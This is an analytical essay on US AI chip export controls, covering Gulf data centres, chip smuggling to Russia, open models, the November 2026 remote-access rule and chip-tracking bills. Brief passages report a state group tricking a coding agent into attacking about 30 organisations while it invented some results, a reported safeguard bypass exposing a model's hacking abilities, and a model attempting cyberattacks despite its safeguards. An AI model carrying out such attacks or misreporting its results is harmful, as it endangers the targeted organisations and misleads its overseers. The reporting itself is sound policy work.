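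These were ordinary cloud facilities. AI data centres are far more expensive, and they are usually larger, which makes them easier to hit. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which is within 200 miles of Iran, would cost at least $250 billion. OpenAI, which planned to take a fifth of the campus, had not signed a lease by September. Emirati officials have discussed building underground and placing drone defences near the sites. EnterpriseAM found that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects across the Gulf had generally continued, despite some delays and much higher insurance costs.

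### Attack, seizure, theft and realignment

The hawks' main argument about exports is that compute will reach the wrong people, and an attack destroys compute instead of transferring it to Iran or China. The strikes are therefore better evidence for a related claim, that American companies should not come to depend on Gulf data centres. How much this matters depends on how much of their compute is in the Gulf. If the Gulf held 3 to 6 percent of the world's compute, as its full plans for the end of 2027 might imply, losing all of it would be very expensive, but the United States would keep its lead.

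Protecting data centres against attack may also make chip diversion harder to detect. The UAE is considering a network of smaller data centres across the country instead of one huge campus. Iran would find the network harder to destroy, but inspectors would have more buildings to visit. This weakens the argument that the chips would be easy to check because they would be in a few large sites.

A host government, or one that replaced it after a coup or a defeat, could instead seize a data centre. It might then lose both its supply of new chips and the software. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) points out that much of this software comes from American companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle. The present Emirati rulers would have little to gain from a seizure. A successor government that Washington already treated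 as an enemy is the more worrying case, because it would have less to lose.

Theft of model weights requires no such break with Washington. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If a secret American model were the same size and used 4 bits for each parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry them out of the building in about 19 minutes:

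(2.8 trillion × 4 bits) ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,120 seconds

An owner whose model weights were stolen would still have its own copy and might not notice the theft, so a lack of public reports is weak evidence that weights are safe. War can increase the risk of theft, because moving data in a hurry creates extra copies. The UAE normally has strict rules on where organisations keep their data, but after the strikes it let some of them move data abroad.

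The remaining danger is that a host country could change sides and keep the chips it bought legally. In 2026 the UAE moved towards Washington, and the war helped it win easier access to chips. But Iran is trying to punish that alignment. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that help attack Iran. If the strikes continued for years, a small Gulf state might restrict the American companies it hosts or look for protection elsewhere.

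The attacks are well documented, but hawks still rely on precedents such as the Suez Canal and on forecasts of how valuable AI will become when they warn of seizure, theft and realignment. That is a reasonable way to assess a rare event, but the damage in Bahrain does not make the forecasts more accurate.

### What has reached Russia

The wider fear is proliferation, the spread of AI capability to governments that Washington regards as dangerous. Russia is the best-documented recipient apart from China. The Indian shipments that Grunewald and Fist mention came from Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai pharmaceutical distributor founded in Moscow in 1995, according to Euromaidan Press' *Indian pharma company channels sanctioned AI servers used by military to Russia* (2024). In *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (2024), Lin, Srivastava and colleagues used trade records to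 trace 1,111 Dell servers that Shreya exported to Russia between April and August 2024. Specifications were available for 998 of them and listed H100s, about 8,000 in total at eight per server.

That is a large number by Russian standards. The internet company Yandex has three supercomputers for AI, all with Nvidia's older A100 chips. Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* gives their combined performance as about 70 petaflops. An A100 contributes up to 19.5 trillion operations per second to that kind of rating, so the three machines contain roughly 3,600 of them. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992:

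- Yandex's supercomputers: 3,600 × 4,992 ≈ 18 million TPP
- Servers from India: 7,984 × 15,832 ≈ 126 million TPP

In five months, one company apparently sent Russia servers with seven times the processing power of these three machines, which include the most powerful one Russia has publicly disclosed. The trade records do not show who used the servers.

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres in four days, then one belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and one that serves the social network VKontakte. Four specialists interviewed for Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) believed the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity, partly because the buildings use outside air for cooling and the fans could have drawn in soot. According to the article, cleaning the machines could take months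 and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years. Yandex has confirmed damage to two of the sites but not to the supercomputers. The title of Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report, is a quote from the head of a Russian internet-freedom group.

If replacement takes years, export controls are part of the reason, along with the worldwide chip shortage. But 8,000 H100s in 2024 would have more than replaced everything Yandex may have lost. Perhaps that route has since closed, or the chips went to users who will not share them. Either way, the controls seem to have made large purchases slow and unreliable for Russia without preventing them.

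More recently Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, used customs data to trace at least $108 million of Nvidia products that reached Russia after the 2022 invasion. Tom's Hardware's *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* reports that most of the sellers Yle investigated had made only one such export. Nearly 80 of the 300 companies later came under American or European sanctions, according to UNN's *Russian companies purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia components*, but sanctions have little effect on a company that a smuggler uses only once. Yle's total is well below the $300 million reported for the Indian servers alone, so its data must be incomplete or leave out Nvidia chips that arrived inside other companies' products.

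### AI in weapons

Investigators have also found Nvidia hardware in the wreckage of Russian weapons. Levytska's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence identified a Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras, in Russia's new S-71 cruise missile. The agency said only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI. The evidence about drones is more specific. The OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025) summarises Ukrainian reports of a drone that uses the same family of chips to find and select targets by itself. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* describes an earlier drone in which a Jetson module helps track objects.

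These cases show that a hostile state puts American AI hardware in weapons, but they have little to do with the tiered rule. A cap on data centres in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi would not have kept the Jetson Orin NX out of the missile. The Orin NX performs about 100 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of at most 800, well below the lowest threshold of 1,600 in the 2023 data-centre controls. Sanctions already forbid its sale to Russia, but anyone in most other countries can buy one. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* quotes Nvidia as saying that used Jetsons are available from many resellers.

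Data-centre chips could still matter to such weapons indirectly, because developers can use them to train the software that recognises a tank. But a model small enough to run on a Jetson takes far less compute to train than a frontier model, and Russia had enough compute to train a small model before 2024.

### Iran and North Korea

The evidence about chips in these two countries is much thinner. UAS Vision's *Russia's New AI Shahed-136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor* describes a drone that came down in Ukraine with a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer, inside. A Telegram channel with military links concluded from photographs that Iran, not Russia, had built it. If the channel was right, Iran has used Jetsons, but that would not show whether it has access to H100s. The main American smuggling prosecutions since August 2025 concern China.

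Iran and North Korea both use AI in cyber operations. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hackers linked to the two countries had used OpenAI's chatbots over the internet, without needing chips of their own, for tasks such as writing code and phishing messages. OpenAI closed the hackers' accounts.

When hawks warn that chips sold to third countries will strengthen Iran or North Korea, they therefore argue largely by analogy. They reason that smugglers who found routes to China could also find routes to Iran, and that the Chinese government, which has passed weapons technology to its partners, could pass on AI too. The Russian case makes the first inference plausible, since a buyer under heavy sanctions got thousands of chips through a neutral country. The inference about the Chinese government has less support. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія в обхід санкцій закупила чипів Nvidia на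 понад 100 млн євро* mentions an investigation by Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel about computer hardware, which found that middlemen in China had sent H100s and H200s to Russia. Even if this is accurate, the middlemen were traders seeking a profit, so it doesn't show that the Chinese government would share AI with its partners.

According to CFR, the older American approach resembled nuclear non-proliferation, in which Washington tried to limit the number of countries with a dangerous technology. The comparison supports the hawks' case insofar as large AI clusters, like enrichment plants, are hard to build and hard to hide. It fails for a finished model, which somebody can copy onto a few disks.

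### Models that anyone can download

The most damaging objection to the hawks' case about smaller hostile states is that these states can run strong models with few chips. The best open models are Chinese and only some months behind the best American ones, and anyone in Moscow or Tehran can download them. If the weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, they fit in the memory of 18 H100s, and three ordinary eight-chip servers leave some memory free for running the model. At $35,000 per chip, those 24 chips cost about $840,000. By comparison, training a model at the tiered rule's threshold takes 100,000 H100s about a month.

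British and American government institutes tested K3's hacking abilities in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of export controls and cyber security, reports the results. In one test, models had to exploit 41 recent flaws in browser software. In another, they had to break through a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

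| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker wants, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through the network, out of 32 steps | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

K3 was clearly worse, and the gap was largest on the hardest task. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and one complete success in ten is enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the testers did.

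The lead may not last long either. In a similar simulation, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public models in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as those available 18 months earlier. At that rate, going from 17 steps to 28.5 would take about five months. This estimate is crude, since progress must slow as models approach the last step, but it is consistent with a lag of months rather than years.

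Hawks can answer that running one copy of a model is different from using it on a large scale. The British figures allow a rough calculation. A full attempt on the simulated network cost about £65, or $87. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, that would pay for 35 hours on one chip. A state that wanted to make 1,000 attempts a day would then need about 1,450 H100s running continuously:

(1,000 × 35) ÷ 24 ≈ 1,450

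The true number is probably lower, because the £65 includes the AI company's profit. So compute limits the scale of an attack, but not by much. Shreya's servers could have run more than 5,000 attempts a day, and the 1,700 H100s that a single buyer could get each year under the tiered rule's small-order allowance could have run 1,000.

The reply is much stronger for nationwide uses. The 8,000 H100s from India could run about 330 copies of K3. Each copy can handle many requests at once, so together they would serve a sizeable intelligence agency, but not the companies, ministries and laboratories of a country with more than 140 million people. A government that wants AI throughout its economy or its weapons research needs chips in quantities that smugglers have so far delivered only to China.

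Hawks can also answer that Russia and Iran can only download what somebody else has trained. If limits on chips slow Chinese developers, they also slow progress in the best open models. This supports controls on China and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, but not restrictions on Indian or Polish buyers. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing their best models. Hostile states would then depend more on their own chips.

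Woodward and Rogoyski compare open models to encryption software in the 1990s. The United States restricted its export as a munition, but researchers published the methods, programmers shared the code, and Washington had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. The comparison is a good argument against trying to control published weights, but a weaker one against controlling chips, which can't be copied like software.

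### The letters about Mythos and Fable

Foreign users can also use American models over the internet. In September 2025 Anthropic detected that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, although it invented some results and only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Chip export controls could not have stopped the group, because it used a commercial service.

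On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control this kind of access directly. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick did not explain why, but cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to their full hacking abilities.

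Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department then retreated in two steps:

- On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. It also exempted the company's foreign employees.
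- On 30 June it withdrew the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users abroad the next day with tighter safeguards.

The legal basis remains uncertain. The Harvard Law Review asked whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad, and American officials had not generally treated remote use of software as an export. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

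The episode supports the hawks' view that advanced AI is a security matter, but it also shows that chip controls alone leave a lot out. Lutnick's letter took effect at once and applied to users who would never own an H100. Even the tiered rule, which also controlled weights, would have let people in middle-tier countries keep using the models online. But Washington can send such a letter only to a company within its reach, so it could cut off access to Fable 5 in Tehran but could not disable a copy of Kimi K3 there.

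Switching off a model also strains diplomatic relations, much as the country caps did. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and the French president said that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it GPS. If allies react to AI controls the same way, Washington will have less influence over how they use the technology, and fewer partners with a reason to help it catch smugglers.

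## The replacement rule and the bills in Congress, November and December 2026

The replacement for the tiered rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It deals mainly with remote access, because Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not buy. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so companies must comply now, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it.

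BIS published the rule but apparently did not write it. The announcement in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a commentary by the law firm WilmerHale, takes this wording as a sign that departments had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If they did, BIS may not have wanted the rule, though it has to enforce it.

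### What the rule requires

According to The National Law Review, a Chinese company that cannot buy advanced AI chips can still get computing power by renting chips abroad, having them smuggled through a third country, or designing its own chip and paying a foreign factory to make it. The rule has provisions against all three methods.

The provision on renting applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Officials review applications case by case. BIS adds up the compute in data centres that share work over a network, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings. Compute used through a middleman also counts towards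 the limit, such as when a Singaporean company rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese one, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

Data-centre operators have duties too, even if they had no part in importing the chips. An operator that bought chips to serve local banks needs permission before it shifts enough of them to Chinese customers to exceed the limit. Operators that were already above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt.

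Sellers must now also obtain the results of the data centre's own checks on its clients, including whether anyone from an arms-embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller clears up the doubt before shipping. Wilful blindness was never a defence under the older rules, but a seller who asked few questions was hard to catch.

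One kind of rental is exempt. A data centre may supply any amount of compute for a "commercial recommender system", software that only ranks or suggests products and content, if the supplier reports it to BIS. The exemption seems to fit the software that chooses videos for TikTok users, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is a large customer of Malaysian data centres. But the same chips can train a language model, so someone would have to monitor what ByteDance ran on them to know whether it was complying.

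To curb smuggling, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and it can add more countries. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS a monthly report. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the UAE that exempts approved buyers, matching the July 2026 arrangement. BIS probably had to restate this requirement because it had moved the UAE out of the country groups that the older one covered.

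The provisions on chip design now require factories that make or package advanced AI chips to get a licence before handing over certain chips, unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Designers based in Israel cannot become authorized, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved. Israel had also been in the middle tier, so this is the second time a rule aimed largely at China has affected it.

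### Two data centres near the limit

Suppose an Indian company has 10,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese software firm. India is not one of the five countries, so only the limit on rented compute matters:

600 × 15,832 ≈ 9.5 million TPP

This is below 12 million, so the company needs no licence. Its suppliers must still be able to show BIS its customer checks. If a second Chinese firm rented another 200 chips, the total would rise to about 12.7 million TPP and the company would need permission.

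Now suppose an American cloud company has 20 racks of Nvidia's GB300 in Malaysia, with 72 chips in each, and wants to rent five racks to a Chinese AI developer. The National Law Review estimates a rack at 3.888 million TPP:

5 × 3.888 million ≈ 19.4 million TPP

The company could bring the racks to Malaysia without a licence because it is American. But it would need a licence for this rental, which exceeds the limit by more than half even though it involves only 360 chips. Three racks would have stayed just below the limit.

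If a data centre is over the limit, a supplier needs a licence to send it any advanced chips, including chips meant for customers with no connection to China. An operator that plans to expand therefore has a strong reason to turn away a Chinese client that would push it over the limit.

Staying under the limit rules out training a frontier model, because 757 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But the same chips could run about 31 copies of Kimi K3, and a Chinese company could rent that many chips in each of 50 unconnected data centres. To train a single model across those sites, it would have to link them, and their compute would then count together. Because the rule restricts training much more than everyday use, it does more for hawks who worry about who builds the next generation of models than for those who worry about cyberattacks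 with existing ones.

### Was renting already illegal?

Suppose a smaller data centre has 500 H100s and rents 300 of them to a Chinese company. Those 300 chips total only 4.7 million TPP, but BIS says the supplier still needs a licence, and has since 2023.

The claim depends on the meaning of "for an entity" in the October 2023 rule. The rule required a licence for chips "for" an entity with its headquarters or parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Most companies took this to mean the buyer or recipient of the hardware. BIS now says that the requirement "is not, and has never been" so narrow, and that chips are also "for" a Chinese company if it rents more than half of a data centre's compute. BIS advises anyone who broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

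BIS's past conduct makes the claim hard to accept. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote use. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* reports that in May 2026, when BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement was still in force, it let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using, "until further notice", chips they had received contrary to its guidance. An operator that relied on this permission now has to decide whether to report itself. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past data-centre projects "contestable".

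BIS has a stronger legal basis for the new limit. Export law has long allowed it to restrict goods according to their use, and its regulations define a "transfer (in-country)" as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. Under that definition, BIS can require a licence when an operator starts renting chips to Chinese customers, even if the chips stay where they are. The legal basis for the licences is more doubtful for operators that were already renting to such customers. Their use of the chips has not changed, and WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

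The dispute may take years to reach a judge. The Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the controls, exempts BIS from most of the usual procedures for challenging federal rules in court. The most likely test is a case in which BIS tries to punish a company for a rental that took place before November 2026. A criminal case would be especially difficult, because prosecutors would have to prove that the company wilfully broke the law when official advice suggested that renting was allowed.

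Hawks who welcome the new limit have good reason to dislike the claim about 2023, because if a court rejected it, the company would escape punishment and BIS would look less credible when enforcing the rest of the rule.

### The old rule and the new one

The new rule formally rescinds most of the tiered rule, including the country groups and the control on model weights.

| | Tiered rule of January 2025, never enforced | Rule of November 2026 |
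|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Buyers everywhere, with exemptions for 18 allies and small orders | Buyers in the countries already under control and in five more; Chinese-owned companies anywhere; foreign data centres above the rental limit |
| Quantity limits | Caps for countries and for vetted companies | No caps on purchases |
| Rented compute | Vetted owners could not let Chinese companies train the most advanced models, but could let most of them run existing ones | Licence needed above 12 million TPP for training or running models, except recommender systems |
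| Model weights | Licence for the most capable closed models | No control |
| Reporting | Vetted buyers count their chips twice a year and list their customers | Suppliers report monthly on exempt American buyers in the five countries, and collect data centres' customer checks |

The new threshold applies only to compute that Chinese and other restricted companies use, so it does not affect a Polish university or an Indian bank. The tiered rule's small-order allowance covered the chips that any one company in the middle tier could buy in a year without a licence. WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low" because the old allowance was more than twice as large, but the two numbers measure different things.

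The new rule is much looser for most of the former middle tier. India and Poland have no cap and need no licence for ordinary purchases, which removes the complaint that Washington had ranked them below other friends. A Malaysian company no longer faces a national cap, but it needs a licence to buy even one server, whereas the tiered rule would have let it buy 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

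### How far the rule meets the hawks' demands

The rule comes closest to what hawks wanted on remote access. CNAS had asked for identity checks on customers who rent very large amounts of compute, and the new checks go further by covering who owns those customers. If Megaspeed's 86,000 chips were H100s and Chinese companies rented them all, the total would be more than a hundred times the rule's limit. The largest remaining gap is that BIS's rule covers only data centres abroad, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, which Feith had complained about. American authorities can at least inspect a data centre there and subpoena its records.

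Smugglers can still use shell companies in some countries, though fewer than before. They allegedly used Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and exports to all three now require licences. Exports to India do not, even though investigators had traced shipments from India to China and Russia. BIS can add India later, but by then the smugglers may have moved again, as Carnegie predicted they would under regional controls. The worldwide customer checks help somewhat, because a front company in Mumbai that claims to run a data centre would have to produce convincing information about its clients.

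The exemption for American companies is also open to abuse. An order like the one for 27 servers in the Earthmade case, too small to need a licence under the tiered rule, would need one now if the recipient were Malaysian. But a smuggler with an American company could set up a Malaysian subsidiary and receive the servers there without a licence. According to the National Law Review (2026), the supplier's monthly report would have to name the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, the quantity and the final destination. This would help investigators discover later that the servers were missing, but would not stop the shipment.

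The rule does little about the largest buyers. CNAS had wanted something like a cap on the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but neither country has one. G42 can buy without a licence until April 2027, and Humain's purchases depend on what officials approve. Since BIS allows no licence exceptions to the data-centre control, G42 should still need permission to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. That requirement would not prevent the UAE from building a very large AI industry of its own.

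The rule also does not revive the tiered rule's security standards for buildings or its control on sending model weights abroad. But officials considering a licence for one of the five countries do weigh how well its government controls exports and cooperates with BIS. This is roughly the incentive FDD wanted, although BIS has not told any government what it must do to get off the list.

Two of the hawks' demands concern timing and staff. The administration had already failed to meet the first by leaving an 18-month gap, but the new rule can still apply to chips that arrived in that period if they remain in foreign data centres, because their owners need permission to rent them to Chinese companies above the limit. A regulation cannot give BIS more money to hire staff. The rule shifts much of the checking to sellers, but BIS will have to process more licence applications, read the monthly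 reports and decide which customer checks to trust.

### The bills in Congress

Most of the bills that hawks favour would put restrictions into law, so that a president could not drop them with a press release. The bills gained support in both parties in November because of the scandal over Jensen Huang and the former Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the company's board (Lau, Frame et al., *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer cited Huang's return as a reason for Congress to act.

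The quickest route is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a Senate amendment proposed by 23 November would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China. The House version contained no comparable limits. Party leaders in both chambers then agreed to attach three bills to the final package. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

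| Bill | Main effect | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restricts Chinese AI companies' remote use of chips abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Makes the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
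| MATCH Act | Restricts more of the equipment that China uses to make chips, including equipment from foreign companies | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled chips | Passed the House in January 2026; not among the three bills |

None of the four was law on 5 December. Both chambers still had to pass the final defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Eastland expected its text within days and reported that the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts had changed little in the negotiations. The three had already survived the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for changes, and at which Nvidia had defeated Senator Banks's GAIN AI Act a year earlier. They were therefore likely, though not certain, to become law.

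#### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act began as a procedure for stopping individual sales. The House version, which the Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, would have made the Commerce Department notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could then have blocked a sale by passing a joint resolution. The president can veto a joint resolution, so opponents of a sale the president supported would usually have needed two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

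A fixed ban is a much stronger restriction. It would change little immediately, because Trump has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwells, but it would stop him from offering them in a trade deal during those 18 months. The ban as Eastland describes it would not cover the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell and had worried hawks most over the previous year. BIS could still approve H200 sales case by case.

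#### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act addresses the argument that Huawei will supply whatever Nvidia cannot sell. Chinese factories need foreign machines to make more processors and memory, and the bill would restrict sales of those machines by companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Washington would first negotiate with allied governments, then apply its own rules to their companies if necessary. An earlier version would have forbidden foreign companies to service restricted machines already in China, but negotiators changed it to require American permission instead.

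This has a better chance of slowing Huawei than limits on Nvidia do, but it carries a larger diplomatic risk. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. The Dutch and Japanese governments already restrict some of these exports, and they might cooperate less if Washington overruled them. Hawks have to judge whether the extra machines they could block are worth more than that cooperation.

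#### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the dispute about BIS's authority. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says the bill passed the House partly because many people saw a gap in the bureau's powers over cloud computing. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* describes the margin as overwhelming. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could require a licence for remote use that posed a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It could then regulate the rental itself, without having to argue that a change of customer is a transfer of hardware. That power might also extend to US data centres if the final text covered chips that have never left the country.

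The bill would not settle whether renting was illegal in 2023. Opponents of BIS's reading could even cite the bill's passage as evidence that the older law did not cover renting. The remote-access provisions in the AI Overwatch Act, which Republican Senator Dave McCormick supports, might provide some of the same authority sooner.

#### Supporters and opponents

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, supports all three bills in the defence package and wants officials to be able to tell which country any exported chip goes to. Industry groups and their allies object to the cost and to the effect on foreign customers. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, urged Congress in the column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to leave out the chip provisions to avoid harming the American industry. That warning applies most strongly to the Chip Security Act, which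 would affect buyers in every country. The ban on Blackwells would cost Nvidia little at present because it already cannot sell them to China.

If negotiators dropped the bills, supporters would have another chance from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers after winning them in the November elections. The Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, had already called for export controls in the defence bill.

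### How a chip can prove where it is

The Chip Security Act depends on technology that the industry described as unready in March 2026. That month John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, issued a statement opposing the bill's "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA (2026)).

The best-known method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it at once, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time sets a maximum distance:

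distance ≤ (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Singapore or on Sumatra, but not in China. Even Hainan, the island off China's south coast, is about 1,900 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

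The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a 5-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not show which country the chip was in. Real connections also take indirect routes and pass through equipment that adds delay. A data centre whose operator reports its location truthfully may therefore fail a strict test unless the trusted server is close.

The result is reliable only if the secret key can't be copied. A smuggler with a copy could have a computer in Malaysia respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen, much as dummy servers with copied serial numbers allegedly fooled inspectors in the Super Micro case. A chip that doesn't respond could be in China, or it could be broken, in storage or disconnected from the internet. Somebody has to investigate each case, preferably before the same buyer receives more chips.

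Location checks also don't show who is using a chip, so hawks who want to prevent both smuggling and rental need the new rule's customer checks as well. Location checks wouldn't stop a host government from using its own chips for surveillance either, because the chips would be in their approved location.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Scott approved the bills, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track where processors are, so that the US government can audit them. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, although software for a whole data centre is easier to introduce than a new security feature inside every chip. The software's value against a dishonest operator depends on whether the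 operator can switch it off or feed it false information without Nvidia noticing.

The requirement would have applied to a company like Megaspeed, which rented out chips in Southeast Asia. If the software had been running there, Nvidia could have learned much sooner that tens of thousands of chips were unaccounted for. But the requirement does not apply to foreign buyers that are not neoclouds, such as a trading company that claims to need a few servers for its own use. Many of the smaller smuggling schemes allegedly relied on such buyers. The requirement is also only company policy, which Nvidia can change at any time. The Chip Security Act would legally require tracking or inventory monitoring for all advanced AI chips sent abroad, regardless of who made or bought them.
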